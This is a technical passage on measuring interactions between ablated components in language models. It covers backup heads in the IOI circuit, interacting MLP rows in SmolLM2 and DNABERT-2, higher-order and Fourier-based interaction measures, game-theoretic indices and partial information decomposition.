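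How the original study of the circuit chose its backups may explain these three. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, it picked heads whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded a threshold after the Name Movers were knocked out. A head can pass that test even if its effect is the same before and after the knockout, but $E$ is nonzero only if the effect changes. The original study also used mean ablation, so the two experiments removed slightly different things.

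This is consistent with the large group effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where removing the Name Movers and their backups together did almost twice the damage predicted from the single ablations. Most of that excess could come from a few heads or from backups that compensate for one another.

### Three rows in one layer of SmolLM2

Tzanakakis and colleagues found all three patterns of single and joint damage in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. They first ablated 36 rows of the layer 7 MLP's output matrix one at a time, choosing rows with a wide range of output sizes. Three of these rows, r227, r749 and r161, had the first, second and fourth largest peak outputs in the layer. The researchers then ablated these three in pairs and measured the rise in loss on ordinary text as a percentage of the intact model's loss.

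| Rows removed | Rise in loss | Sum of single rises | $E$, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| r227 | 698.9% | | |
| r161 | 287.2% | | |
| r749 | 2.2% | | |
| r227 and r161 | 866.6% | 986.1% | −119.5 |
| r227 and r749 | 772.9% | 701.1% | +71.8 |
| r161 and r749 | 2.1% | 289.4% | −287.3 |

The first pair is mildly sub-additive. Removing r161 adds 287.2 points when r227 is present and still adds 167.7 when r227 is gone. This could mean that r161 partly depends on r227, or only that a model whose loss has already risen eightfold has less performance left to lose.

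Removing r227 and r749 together does more damage than the two separate removals added together. Removing r749 does 2.2 points of damage in the intact model and 74.0 once r227 is gone. This suggests r749 behaves somewhat like a backup for r227, though a poor one, since losing r227 alone is still catastrophic.

In the last pair, removing r161 alone nearly quadruples the loss, while removing r749 alone barely changes it. Removing both brings the loss back to about where removing r749 alone would leave it. The interaction is negative, as for an AND switch, but with an AND switch the second removal would leave the model just as damaged, whereas here it repairs the damage. Removing r749 raises the loss by 2.2 points when r161 is present and lowers it by 285.1 points when r161 has been removed. Because the effect changes sign, the interaction is negative on every increasing scale of the loss.

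Geneticists would call this suppression. In the virus T4, when a mutation reduces the number of tail fibres, reducing the number of base plates as well can restore the balance between them. By analogy, r749 may write something that is harmless only while r161 offsets it.

The weights of the two rows are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, in which the rows write opposite values that normally cancel. The rows have a cosine similarity of +0.395, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. That is the highest of all 19,900 pairs among the layer's 200 largest rows, whose similarities average almost exactly zero. The two outputs should therefore tend to rise and fall together. A later layer could still subtract one from the other, since each row writes to a different number in the residual stream, but Tzanakakis and colleagues did not test this and propose no mechanism.

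They took seriously the possibility that a bug had produced the measured joint rise of 2.1%. If their code had accidentally restored r161 while removing r749, the "joint" run would have removed only r749, and the loss would have risen by 2.2%. But their repeat with separate code, described earlier, gave the same values, and the order in which they removed the rows made no difference. With the suspected bug, removing r749 first and r161 second would have left only r161 missing, and the loss would have risen by 287%.

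The result shows that such a pair exists in one model, but not that such pairs are common. The IOI circuit provides a similar case on a larger scale. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit's 26 heads have been removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report an interaction of −2.52 between the two groups.

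### Epistasis without influence

Rows r161 and r749 belong to the same matrix, and the model computes their outputs at the same time, so removing one cannot change the output of the other. The same is true of two heads in one layer, and of the DNABERT-2 rows with the large positive $E$. In Pythia models, though not in GPT-2, it is also true of a head and the MLP in its layer, because both read the same input.

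Components in the same layer can interact through later layers, and those layers can determine the sign of $E$. Suppose that two heads in one layer each add 2 to the input of a later neuron, which outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, either head is enough and the pair forms an OR switch. If the threshold is 3, it takes both heads to exceed it and the pair forms an AND switch. The heads do the same thing in both cases, so the sign of $E$ depends only on the neuron's threshold.

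It would therefore be wrong to draw an arrow from A to B in a circuit diagram just because $E$ is far from zero.

Nor does an $E$ of zero show that two components are unrelated. Suppose that A and B do one job that needs both of them and another that either can do alone, and that each job adds 1 to the outcome. The outcome is

$$ab + (a + b - ab) = a + b.$$

The two effects add exactly. The intact outcome is 2, removing either component lowers it to 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. All four runs match those of two independent components, so no formula applied to them could distinguish the two cases. An experimenter would need a separate outcome for each job, or prompts that involve only one job.

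### Why the rules for ordering genes don't carry over

Geneticists use double mutants to work out the order in which genes act. Mice that lack working copies of both agouti and extension are yellow like the extension mutant, not black like the agouti mutant, so the rule for signalling pathways places extension after agouti. This order is correct, because the extension gene codes for a receptor that the agouti protein blocks.

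The rule is reversed for a chain of chemical steps, where the double mutant looks like the mutant that lacks the earlier step. If one enzyme turns a white substance red and the next turns the red substance purple, losing the first enzyme leaves the product white and losing the second leaves it red. Losing both also leaves it white.

Both rules work only if the single mutants look different from each other, the mutations remove each gene's function completely, and the two genes lie on one path with no way around them. The geneticist also has to know which kind of pathway it is. Neural network experiments often don't meet these conditions. In an AND switch, each single ablation does the same damage as the joint one, so there is no difference between the single ablations to interpret. Mean ablation leaves part of a component's usual output in place, and the residual stream carries information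 around every component.

The signalling rule and the chemical rule would both wrongly order the SmolLM2 rows r161 and r749, which act at the same time. Removing both rows looks like removing r749 alone, so the signalling rule would place r749 after r161, and the chemical rule would place it before.

In a single forward pass, a transformer component can influence only components later in the stack. The architecture therefore determines the possible order of influence, but not whether one component actually influences another.

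### A fifth run

The natural follow-up is to check whether B changes when A is removed. Measuring B's total effect on the outcome again adds nothing, because by definition it changes by exactly $E$. It is more informative to measure B's own output and its direct effect, which is the part that reaches the final scores without passing through other components.

If A comes before B, one more run can separate B's response from what happens further on. The experimenter removes A but holds B's output at the value it had in the intact model, and lets everything else respond. Call the outcome $M_A^{*}$. Adding and subtracting it in the definition of $E$ gives

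$$E = \left(M_A - M_A^{*}\right) + \left(M_A^{*} + M_B - M_0 - M_{AB}\right).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the change in B's output. It is positive if B compensates for the loss of A, and negative if B works less well without A. The second bracket is the interaction that remains when B's output stays fixed, which must come from how later parts of the network combine the two components' effects.

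The invented pair of heads from the start has logit differences of 3.0 intact, 2.6 without A, 2.5 without B and 1.0 without both, so $E = 1.1$. If the logit difference were 1.9 with A removed and B held fixed, the first bracket would be 0.7 and the second 0.4, so B's response would account for most of the interaction.

For two components in the same layer, removing A cannot change B's output, so the first bracket is zero. This limits which Name Movers some of the reputed backup heads in the IOI circuit could respond to losing. L9H0 shares layer 9 with two of the Name Movers and comes before the third, so it cannot respond to the loss of any of them. L10H2 can respond to the loss of the two in layer 9, but not to the loss of L10H0, which is in its own layer. Its positive $E$ could come from such a response or from later layers, and the published figures do not separate these two sources.

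B's output can change because A feeds B directly or because A influences a third component that feeds B. Holding the components between A and B at their intact values as well would isolate the direct connection.

### Conflicting labels

Three studies from 2026 attach nearly the same words to opposite results.

| Study | Joint damage above the sum | Joint damage below the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | "synergy", "coupling" | "redundancy" |
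| *Gotta Catch them all* | "synergistic" | "strongly redundant", "backup" |
| Tomaszewski | "redundancy" | "synergistic", "complementary" |

When two components work in series, breaking the chain at either link loses the same contribution. Adding the single damages counts that loss twice, so the damage from removing both is sub-additive. If the components are redundant and each can do the job alone, removing one loses nothing, and the damage appears only when both are gone. Sub-additive damage can be mistaken for redundancy because redundant components do overlapping work, but adding the single damages counts that work twice only if removing either component loses it.

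The largest interaction that Shreyas and colleagues measured shows the problem. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, removing a set of attention heads had an effect of 5.557, removing a set of MLP neurons had an effect of 2.071, and removing both had an effect of 5.822. They describe this as pronounced redundancy. But if the neurons were backups for the heads, removing them should have had a larger effect after the heads were gone than it did alone, and it added only 0.265. The result fits neurons that depend on the heads' output, or an outcome with little room left to fall. Shreyas and colleagues also point out that this is a single measurement.

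The labels in *Gotta Catch them all* have a further problem, because the outcome is KL divergence, and even independent effects don't add on that measure. For small changes, the ratio of joint to summed divergence for two independent components can be anywhere from 0 to 2. The ratios are between 1.43 and 1.74 for the three "synergistic" pairs and between 0.16 and 0.28 for the three "strongly redundant" pairs, so all six pairs are compatible with no interaction.

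One of the supposed backup pairs, L22H10 and L22H11, had a joint divergence of 0.004, while its single divergences summed to 0.019. At least one single divergence was therefore 0.0095 or more, and removing the other head as well undid over half of it. Two heads that push the output in opposite directions would produce this pattern. If one head were a backup for the other, removing both should do more damage than removing either alone.

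Readers comparing studies should therefore ignore the labels, check whether a higher score means better or worse performance, and then recompute $E$ from the four outcomes.

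## Testing more than two components

Three components can back one another up even when no two of them appear to interact. Suppose A, B and C can each do a job alone, so the job fails only when all three are ablated. Single and double ablations then do no damage, $E$ is zero for all three pairs, and a complete pairwise screen would find no interaction.

### The formula for three or more components

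Let $d_S$ be the damage from ablating every component in a set $S$, with $d_\emptyset = 0$ for the intact model. The epistasis of a set $T$ is

$$E_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, d_S,$$

where the sum runs over all subsets of $T$, and $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$. The damage from the whole set has a plus sign, the sets with one component fewer have a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule from counting problems. For two components it gives the usual $E$, and for three it gives

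$$E_{ABC} = d_{ABC} - d_{AB} - d_{AC} - d_{BC} + d_A + d_B + d_C.$$

$E_{ABC}$ is the joint damage minus the three single damages and the three pairwise interactions. It is also the change in $E_{AB}$ when C is removed. In the example of the three backups, it equals the whole damage from losing the job.

For the three SmolLM2 rows from the previous section, the single damages sum to 988.3% and the pairwise interactions to −335.0 points, so the predicted rise in loss from removing all three is 653.3%. If the measured rise were 800%, $E_{ABC}$ would be +146.7 points.

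The sign of epistasis is harder to interpret for three or more components than for a pair. If three components form an AND switch, every ablation does the same damage of 1, so $E_{ABC} = 1 - 3 + 3 = +1$. Three mutual backups also give +1. For AND switches, the sign alternates with the number of components, so two give −1, three give +1 and four give −1. Eble, Joswig and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher-order interactions in fitness landscapes are sparse* that the sign of epistasis becomes arbitrary in higher dimensions and that false discoveries become common. Sampling error adds to the false discoveries. Each extra component doubles the number of terms, which raises the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ if the outcomes have independent errors of equal size.

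The number of runs also doubles with each added component, where one run tests one state of the model on the whole set of prompts. A pair needs four runs, three components need eight, and ten need 1,024. Screening all pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 joint runs, plus 145 for the single ablations and the intact model. There are 487,344 sets of three heads. Testing every subset of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit would take 67 million runs.

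### A set's damage as a sum of interactions

The terms $E_T$ account for the damage from any set $C$ exactly:

$$d_C = \sum_{i \in C} d_i + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} E_T.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching. When each $E_T$ is replaced by its definition, the damage from a smaller set $S$ appears once for every $T$ that contains $S$, with alternating signs. If $C$ has $k$ components that are not in $S$, those signs sum to $(1-1)^k = 0$, so only $d_C$ is left. For ten heads, the sum has 10 single effects, 45 pairwise terms and 968 higher-order terms.

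The theorem holds for any network and any outcome, so it is not, by itself, evidence of how a particular network works. Its practical use depends on whether the higher-order terms are small enough to ignore.

The same algebra applies to groups. If $P$ and $Q$ are two groups with no components in common, $d_{P \cup Q} - d_P - d_Q$ is the sum of every $E_T$ whose set includes at least one component from each group. Four runs therefore measure the total interaction between the groups. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend a similar check for a single group, which compares the joint damage with the sum of the single damages. A difference proves that some components interact, but equality doesn't prove that none do, because interactions can cancel.

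The IOI circuit shows how large these totals can be. Ablating its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by more than ablating all 144 heads in the model (4.75 against 3.68). Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this ordering on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so adding the two effects predicts a drop of 6.19 for the whole model. The shortfall is the interaction of −2.52 between the two groups reported in the previous section. It combines about $2 \times 10^{43}$ terms, many of which may have cancelled.

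Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and treating the damage, here 1.44, as a measure of what the circuit is missing. That figure includes every interaction among the 118 heads, so choosing heads by their single effects does not guarantee that the set will perform well as a whole.

Group tests can also locate an interaction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives these damages for the three Name Movers and their eight documented backups, out of an intact logit difference of 2.57:

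| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group is close to additive on its own. The interaction between the groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, which more than accounts for the gap between 1.30 and 0.67. Removing a single backup reduces performance by 0.102 on average when the Name Movers are also removed, compared with 0.046 when they are intact. That increase adds up to 0.45 over eight heads. The remaining 0.27 comes from interaction terms with two or more backups, so the backups also compensate for one another when the Name Movers are missing.

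### Fitting formulas to a sample of ablations

Instead of measuring all 1,024 combinations of ten components, a researcher can measure some of them, fit a formula, and test its predictions on the rest. Tzanakakis and colleagues did this with ten high-gain rows in DNABERT-2, including the strongly super-additive pair r264 and r294. They compared four formulas:

- the sum of the measured single damages, with nothing fitted
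- the same sum multiplied by one fitted factor
- a separate fitted contribution for each row, still added together
- fitted row contributions plus a term for each of the 45 pairs

They scored each formula by its $R^2$ on 20 combinations that they had not used for fitting. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the rows at half strength, the plain sum scored −0.023, the fitted row contributions 0.517, and the formula with pair terms 0.888. Under full ablation, pair terms raised the score from 0.581 to 0.790.

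The fitted row contributions predicted damage better than the plain sum, which is evidence of interaction. If effects added exactly, the single damages would predict every combination, and fitting could not improve on them. Comparing the last two formulas tests whether adding pair terms improves the predictions further. The pair terms reduced the average error by 55% at half strength and 24% under full ablation, and they helped in all 100 alternative splits of the data. The largest of the 45 pair terms belonged to r264 and r294 at both strengths, which agrees with the direct test of that pair.

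Under full ablation, the pairwise formula leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. This could be due to higher-order interactions or to errors in estimating 55 coefficients from a limited sample. Adding third-order terms for the rows in the strongest pairs and testing them on new combinations would help distinguish these explanations.

Geneticists use regression in the same way. *The context-dependence of mutations* (2015) describes fitting terms up to a chosen order, either to limit how much epistasis the regression includes or to predict combinations of many mutations. A fitted pair term differs from $E$ in the intact model because it reflects all the combinations in the sample and absorbs part of any third-order interaction that the formula leaves out.

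### Assuming that few interactions are large

If only a few of the possible interactions are large, it may be possible to find them without deciding in advance how many components they involve. Methods for doing this usually start from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a version of the Fourier transform for variables with two states. Let $x_i$ be +1 if component $i$ is intact and −1 if it is ablated. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of protein mutations, writes the outcome as

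$$f(x) = \sum_S \epsilon_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad \epsilon_S = 2^{-n} \sum_x f(x) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Each coefficient $\epsilon_S$ measures the contribution of one set of components. The second sum runs over all $2^n$ combinations of states. With two components, $\epsilon_{AB} = -E/4$. With more, $\epsilon_{AB}$ is $-1/4$ times the average of $E_{AB}$ over all possible states of the other components.

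Compressed sensing methods recover a few large unknowns from fewer measurements than there are unknowns. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) notes that several measured fitness landscapes are sparse (most of their coefficients are near zero), and that sparsity determines how many measurements these methods need. Eble and colleagues also found few higher-order interactions in data from genetics and gut microbes, but those few had significant effects on fitness.

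How sparse the interactions are depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* argues that a nonlinear readout can turn a sparse landscape into a dense one, so with a poorly chosen outcome, the interactions take more measurements to find and are harder to interpret.

Sparsity also depends on the kind of interaction. If any one of ten components is enough to do a job, the Fourier transform spreads the interaction over 1,023 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. The formula based on the intact model needs only one nonzero term, $E_T = 1$ for the full set. Sparse Fourier methods are therefore poorly suited to finding large groups of components that can replace one another.

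*SPEX* (2025) adapts a sparse Walsh–Hadamard algorithm from 2014 to explain language models. The original algorithm failed on every problem studied in the paper, so *SPEX* modifies it heavily. One advantage of Walsh–Hadamard coefficients is that small errors in the measured outcomes cause only small errors in the coefficients.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) applies a related method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses the estimated coefficients to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model, then tests the pruned model on high-school US history questions. This model was more accurate than one pruned using the baseline, LASSO, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero. The result suggests that modelling interactions helps to choose heads, but it does not confirm any particular interaction. Testing the highest-ranked pairs directly, with four runs each, would show whether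 those heads interact.

*ProxySPEX* also measures the "energy" of interactions, which is the sum of their squared Fourier coefficients. Interactions account for a markedly larger share of the total energy in deeper layers, especially for heads in the same layer. Squaring discards the signs, so the energy does not show whether heads tend to be super-additive or sub-additive.

### Removing known components first

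A researcher who already knows some important components can remove them and see which others become more important. For a removed set $S$ and another component $u$, the change in the damage from removing $u$ is

$$\left(d_{S \cup \{u\}} - d_S\right) - d_u = \sum_{\emptyset \ne R \subseteq S} E_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

The right-hand side includes every interaction, of any order, between $u$ and the removed components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this for changes in a model's whole list of logits. With the three Name Movers removed, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 runs. Pairing each of those heads with each Name Mover would take 423 joint runs and would miss the higher-order interactions.

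The method tests for self-repair, in which a network compensates for a missing component within the same run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a simple construction to show that no measure based on one component at a time in the intact model can find a perfect backup. Let $q$ be 1 when the main component works and 0 when it is missing, let $a$ be the backup's activity, and let the answer's score depend on $q + (1-q)a$. The score depends entirely on $a$ when $q = 0$, but changing $a$ has no effect when $q = 1$, so in the intact model the backup has the same zero gradient and zero ablation effect as a component that does nothing.

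The method's ranking puts a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking by single ablations in the intact model does so 60% of the time, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model 67%. Ranking heads only by their effect after the Name Movers are removed reaches 76%. Most of the method's advantage comes from comparing each head's effect with and without the Name Movers, because this discounts heads that were important all along. Still, only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups.

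The ranking is based on how much the size of an effect grows, measured over the model's whole output distribution, so it can differ from a ranking by $E$. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that removing the Negative Name Mover L10H7 from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, whereas removing it after the Name Movers are gone lowers the difference by 0.27. $E$ is therefore +1.52, larger than for any of the reputed backups. But the size of the effect on the logit difference shrinks from 1.25 to 0.27, so a ranking by growth in that effect would put L10H7 near the bottom.

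Self-repair in this circuit can be measured by each group of heads' direct contribution to the logit difference. In the intact model, the Name Movers contribute 2.52, the eight backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. Removing the Name Movers raises the backups' contribution to 1.68 and the other heads' to 0.39, so the logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. The documented backups thus provide about half of the compensation. The rest comes from other heads, probably including Negative Name Movers that no longer oppose the right answer.

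To check that the backups' response matters, the researchers removed the Name Movers and held the outputs of all eight backups at their values in the intact network. The logit difference fell by another 0.57. This test applies the fifth run from the previous section to a group.

The average damage from removing a backup also rose steadily, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, as the experimenters reduced the Name Movers from full strength to zero in four equal steps. Constant curvature predicts a straight line like this when one ablation varies in strength and the other stays complete. In the DNABERT-2 pair, by contrast, most of the interaction appeared only near full removal.

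The evidence outside the IOI circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of removed heads, the method's ranking correlated only 0.12 on average with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to repair. In eight other models, removing the heads it selected along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads along with them, but AtP*, a gradient-based method, did slightly better on average. The method also needs a well-chosen starting set. Adding four unrelated heads to the Name Movers lowered the 94% figure to 74%.

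### Searching for sets and screening feature pairs

If no important components are known in advance, one can search directly for sets with a large joint effect. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for the set of at most $S$ components whose replacement has the largest effect on an outcome. With $N$ components, the number of candidate sets grows roughly as $N^S$ if $S$ is fixed, and exponentially in $N$ if $S$ is a fixed fraction of $N$.

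Their method avoids checking each set by giving every component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how its original output is mixed with a replacement. It uses gradients to adjust these numbers, and a penalty gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1 until few enough components remain selected. On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, the method was 229 times faster than a greedy search, which adds the best single component at each step, and it found sets with nearly as large an effect. It was also 1.76 times faster than taking the components with the largest single effects, and its sets had a larger effect.

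Partial settings can reveal backups that both of those simpler searches would miss. If either A or B is enough for a task, reducing A does nothing while B is at full strength, but does some harm once B is also reduced. A set of strong, independent components would also have a large joint effect, so the selected components still need the single and joint tests to show whether they interact.

Yan and colleagues also measured pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and found joint effects both above and below the sum of the heads' separate effects. Their outcome for gender bias is the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. Effects on a ratio may multiply, so some of these interactions could disappear on a log scale.

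Learned features are harder to screen because a model can have many thousands of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) scores each pair of features without ablations. A crosscoder describes activity in many layers at once as a combination of a few active features. For each MLP neuron, the method finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. It then scores every other active feature by its contribution to that input, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights.

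The score measures how much features share a neuron, which is not the same as epistasis. Many neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the input stays positive when either feature or both are removed, the features' effects on that neuron's output add exactly, yet the score can be large. Ablations chosen with this score gave qualitatively similar results to ablations chosen with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which takes exponentially more computation. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose pairs for a four-run test.

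The same work shows that interactions depend on how researchers divide a network into features. With a standard crosscoder for a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 10% of the performance achieved with all features. A second crosscoder, trained on the same model to reduce interactions, preserved 63%.

### Averaging over backgrounds

Once there are more than two components, a pair no longer has a single value of $E$. If the components in a set $R$ are already missing, the interaction between A and B is

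$$E_{AB \mid R} = d_{R \cup \{A,B\}} - d_{R \cup \{A\}} - d_{R \cup \{B\}} + d_R.$$

For ten heads, each pair has 256 possible backgrounds $R$ and therefore 256 values of $E$. The value in the intact model is the one for an empty $R$. In genetics, *The relation between alignment covariance and background-averaged epistasis* (2017) draws the same distinction between local epistasis, which starts from a chosen reference sequence, and epistasis averaged over all combinations of the other mutations.

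Interaction indices from game theory differ mainly in how they weight the backgrounds. The Banzhaf index gives every background the same weight, so it matches the Walsh–Hadamard coefficient apart from a constant factor. With $n$ components, the Shapley interaction index gives each background the weight

$$\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-2)!}{(n-1)!}.$$

The Shapley interaction index gives each set of backgrounds with the same number of missing components a total weight of $1/(n-1)$. For ten heads, the intact model has a weight of 1/9 in this index and 1/256 in the Banzhaf index. Both indices usually measure the gain from adding components, so their signs are opposite to the sign of $E$.

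Such averages make sense in evolution, where a mutation may occur in many genetic backgrounds. They are harder to justify for a trained network that people use only intact. In an equal-weight average over all of GPT-2 small's heads, the typical background lacks 71 of the other 142 heads, and the model may no longer do anything recognizable. Averaging over a small set of chosen components, as in the DNABERT-2 experiment, leaves most of the network in place.

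MacLeod and colleagues, who did most of this work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, average over replacement values as well. Let $f(x, y)$ be an outcome that depends on two inputs or components, with values $x_0$ and $y_0$ on the current prompt. Their Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD) starts with the current outcome and subtracts the average outcome over a data set. It then subtracts how much $x_0$ matters for an average $y$ and how much $y_0$ matters for an average $x$. If $f = xy$, and the averages of the two values are $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, what remains is

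$$(x_0 - \mu_x)(y_0 - \mu_y) - \text{Cov}(x, y).$$

The two invented heads used earlier output 11 and 9, and each has an average output of 10. If they vary independently, their covariance is zero and the interaction is −1. Under mean ablation, the outcome is 99 with neither head ablated, 90 with the first ablated, 110 with the second ablated and 100 with both ablated. This gives $E = 90 + 110 - 99 - 100 = +1$, which has the same size as the interaction but the opposite sign.

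The two approaches differ when there are more than two components. GWPD measures a pair's interaction while averaging over the values of everything else, so it builds up from an average state, whereas $E$ starts from the intact model and removes components.

The related Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD) describes a whole data set instead of one prompt. Its interaction term for two inputs $x$ and $y$ is the average outcome when both come from the same example, minus the average when they are drawn independently. For $f = xy$, this difference is the covariance of $x$ and $y$. The interaction term can be zero even if $x$ and $y$ interact on every prompt, because it also depends on whether their values vary together.

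### The three-way XOR

Three-way XOR shows how much the choice of background can matter. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct output is 1, and ablating an input replaces it with a fair coin flip. Ablating any one input makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average falls from 1 to 1/2. Ablating a second or third input has no further effect.

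If we start from the intact model, ablating one, two or all three components does the same damage, 1/2. Each pair therefore has $E = 1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 = -1/2$, and $E_{ABC} = 1/2 - 3/2 + 3/2 = +1/2$. This is the pattern of a three-way AND switch, because the output is reliable only when all three inputs are intact.

The result is different when the test starts with all three inputs replaced. Restoring one or two inputs leaves the average output at 1/2, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. The average changes only when the third input is also restored, so the third-order term accounts for the whole effect.

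Aghilar and colleagues prove that interaction indices disagree in the same way. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-SHAP put the third-order effect in a separate term and give every pair a value of zero. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a value of size 1/4. For A and B, it gives equal weight to the interaction with C intact, which has size 1/2, and the interaction with C replaced, which is zero.

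| Measure | State of the third input | Value for each pair, with $E$'s sign |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ in the intact model | Intact | −1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index | Average of intact and replaced | −1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP | Replaced | 0 |

If the correct output is 0, replacing an input raises the average output instead of lowering it, and every nonzero measure changes sign. Averaging over all inputs would then give zero for every measure in the table. Scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of the raw output avoids this cancellation.

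All three values are correct for the backgrounds they use, but a reader who sees only a table of zeros could conclude that the inputs don't interact. The value of −1/4 mixes a third-order effect into a pairwise score, so a reader cannot tell from it whether A and B interact by themselves or only when C is intact. Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed score per pair is inadequate, and propose a profile of unique, redundant and synergistic contributions instead. Their theorem covers only this example, but they note that the same problem arises whenever all the interaction, measured from the fully replaced state, is at third order or above. An experimenter can check for it by measuring a pair twice, once with a third component intact and once with it ablated. The difference between the two values of $E$ is $E_{ABC}$.

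## What informational measures compute and where they part from epistasis

The unique, redundant and synergistic contributions that Aghilar and colleagues propose come from information theory, where researchers usually calculate them without ablating anything. They run the intact network on many inputs, record the activity of two components and the outcome for each, and calculate how well the activity predicts the outcome. Recordings and ablations can lead to quite different conclusions about the same pair, so informational redundancy and synergy do not necessarily indicate backup and dependence, respectively.

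### Entropy, mutual information and net synergy

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times out of four has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The mutual information between A and Y is the average amount by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about Y,

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

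where $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent, so it can detect relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

With two sources, A and B, and one target, Y, the natural next step is to compare the information that the sources provide together with the sum of what they provide separately:

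$$N = I(A,B;Y) - I(A;Y) - I(B;Y).$$

This quantity is usually called interaction information. Some authors define it with the opposite sign, so "net synergy" is a clearer name for $N$. It looks very much like $E$, with bits of information in place of damage.

$N$ can be zero even when the sources share some information about the target and provide other information only jointly. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example in which the target consists of a letter and a digit. Both sources contain the letter, and the digit is the XOR of a second bit from each source. One bit is therefore available from either source and another only from the pair, and the two cancel in $N$.

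### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to separate what $N$ combines. Their partial information decomposition (PID) splits the joint information into redundancy $R$, which either source provides, unique information $U_A$ and $U_B$, and synergy $S$, which only the two together provide. These parts, called atoms, have to agree with ordinary mutual information:

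$$I(A;Y) = R + U_A,$$
$$I(B;Y) = R + U_B,$$
$$I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S.$$

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives $N = S - R$. A negative $N$ means that redundancy exceeds synergy. Negative values had puzzled researchers because information is normally positive.

However, there are only three equations for four unknowns. If $R$ and $S$ each rise by a tenth of a bit and both unique terms fall by the same amount, every equation still holds. A PID therefore needs a separate definition of redundancy, which information theory doesn't supply.

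For example, suppose the inputs to an AND switch, A and B, are independent fair bits. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. When A is 0 the output is 0, and when A is 1 the output equals B, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so A provides 0.311 bits about the output, as does B. Together they provide all 0.811 bits because they determine the output. These figures fix $N$ at 0.189, but $R$ could be anything from 0 to 0.311 without making any atom negative.

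In the 2011 version of their paper, Griffith and Koch reasoned that independent sources have nothing in common and so cannot be redundant. For an AND switch, this gives redundancy $R = 0$, 0.311 bits of unique information from each input, and synergy $S = 0.189$ bits. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least information that any source provides about each value of the target, averaged over those values. The two inputs of an AND switch are interchangeable, so the averaged minimum equals the 0.311 bits that each provides. That leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Griffith and Koch revised their position in the 2012 version, giving the AND switch a positive redundancy.

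### Nineteen definitions of redundancy

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. The disagreement began with a simple case in which the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is a copy of both. Each source provides one bit about every value of the target, so Williams and Beer's definition gives one bit of redundancy, even though the sources carry information about different halves of the target. The equations then require one bit of synergy. Critics objected that the definition compares amounts of information and ignores its content.

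Minimum mutual information, a simpler and popular definition, has the same weakness. It sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(A;Y)$ and $I(B;Y)$, so the less informative source never has any unique information. Two unrelated components that are equally informative about an outcome will therefore look completely redundant.

Other definitions avoid this result but give up something else. With three or more sources, no measure that meets the most basic requirements can also have all of these properties:

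- no atom is negative
- renaming the values of a variable changes nothing
- independent sources have no redundancy about a target that copies them

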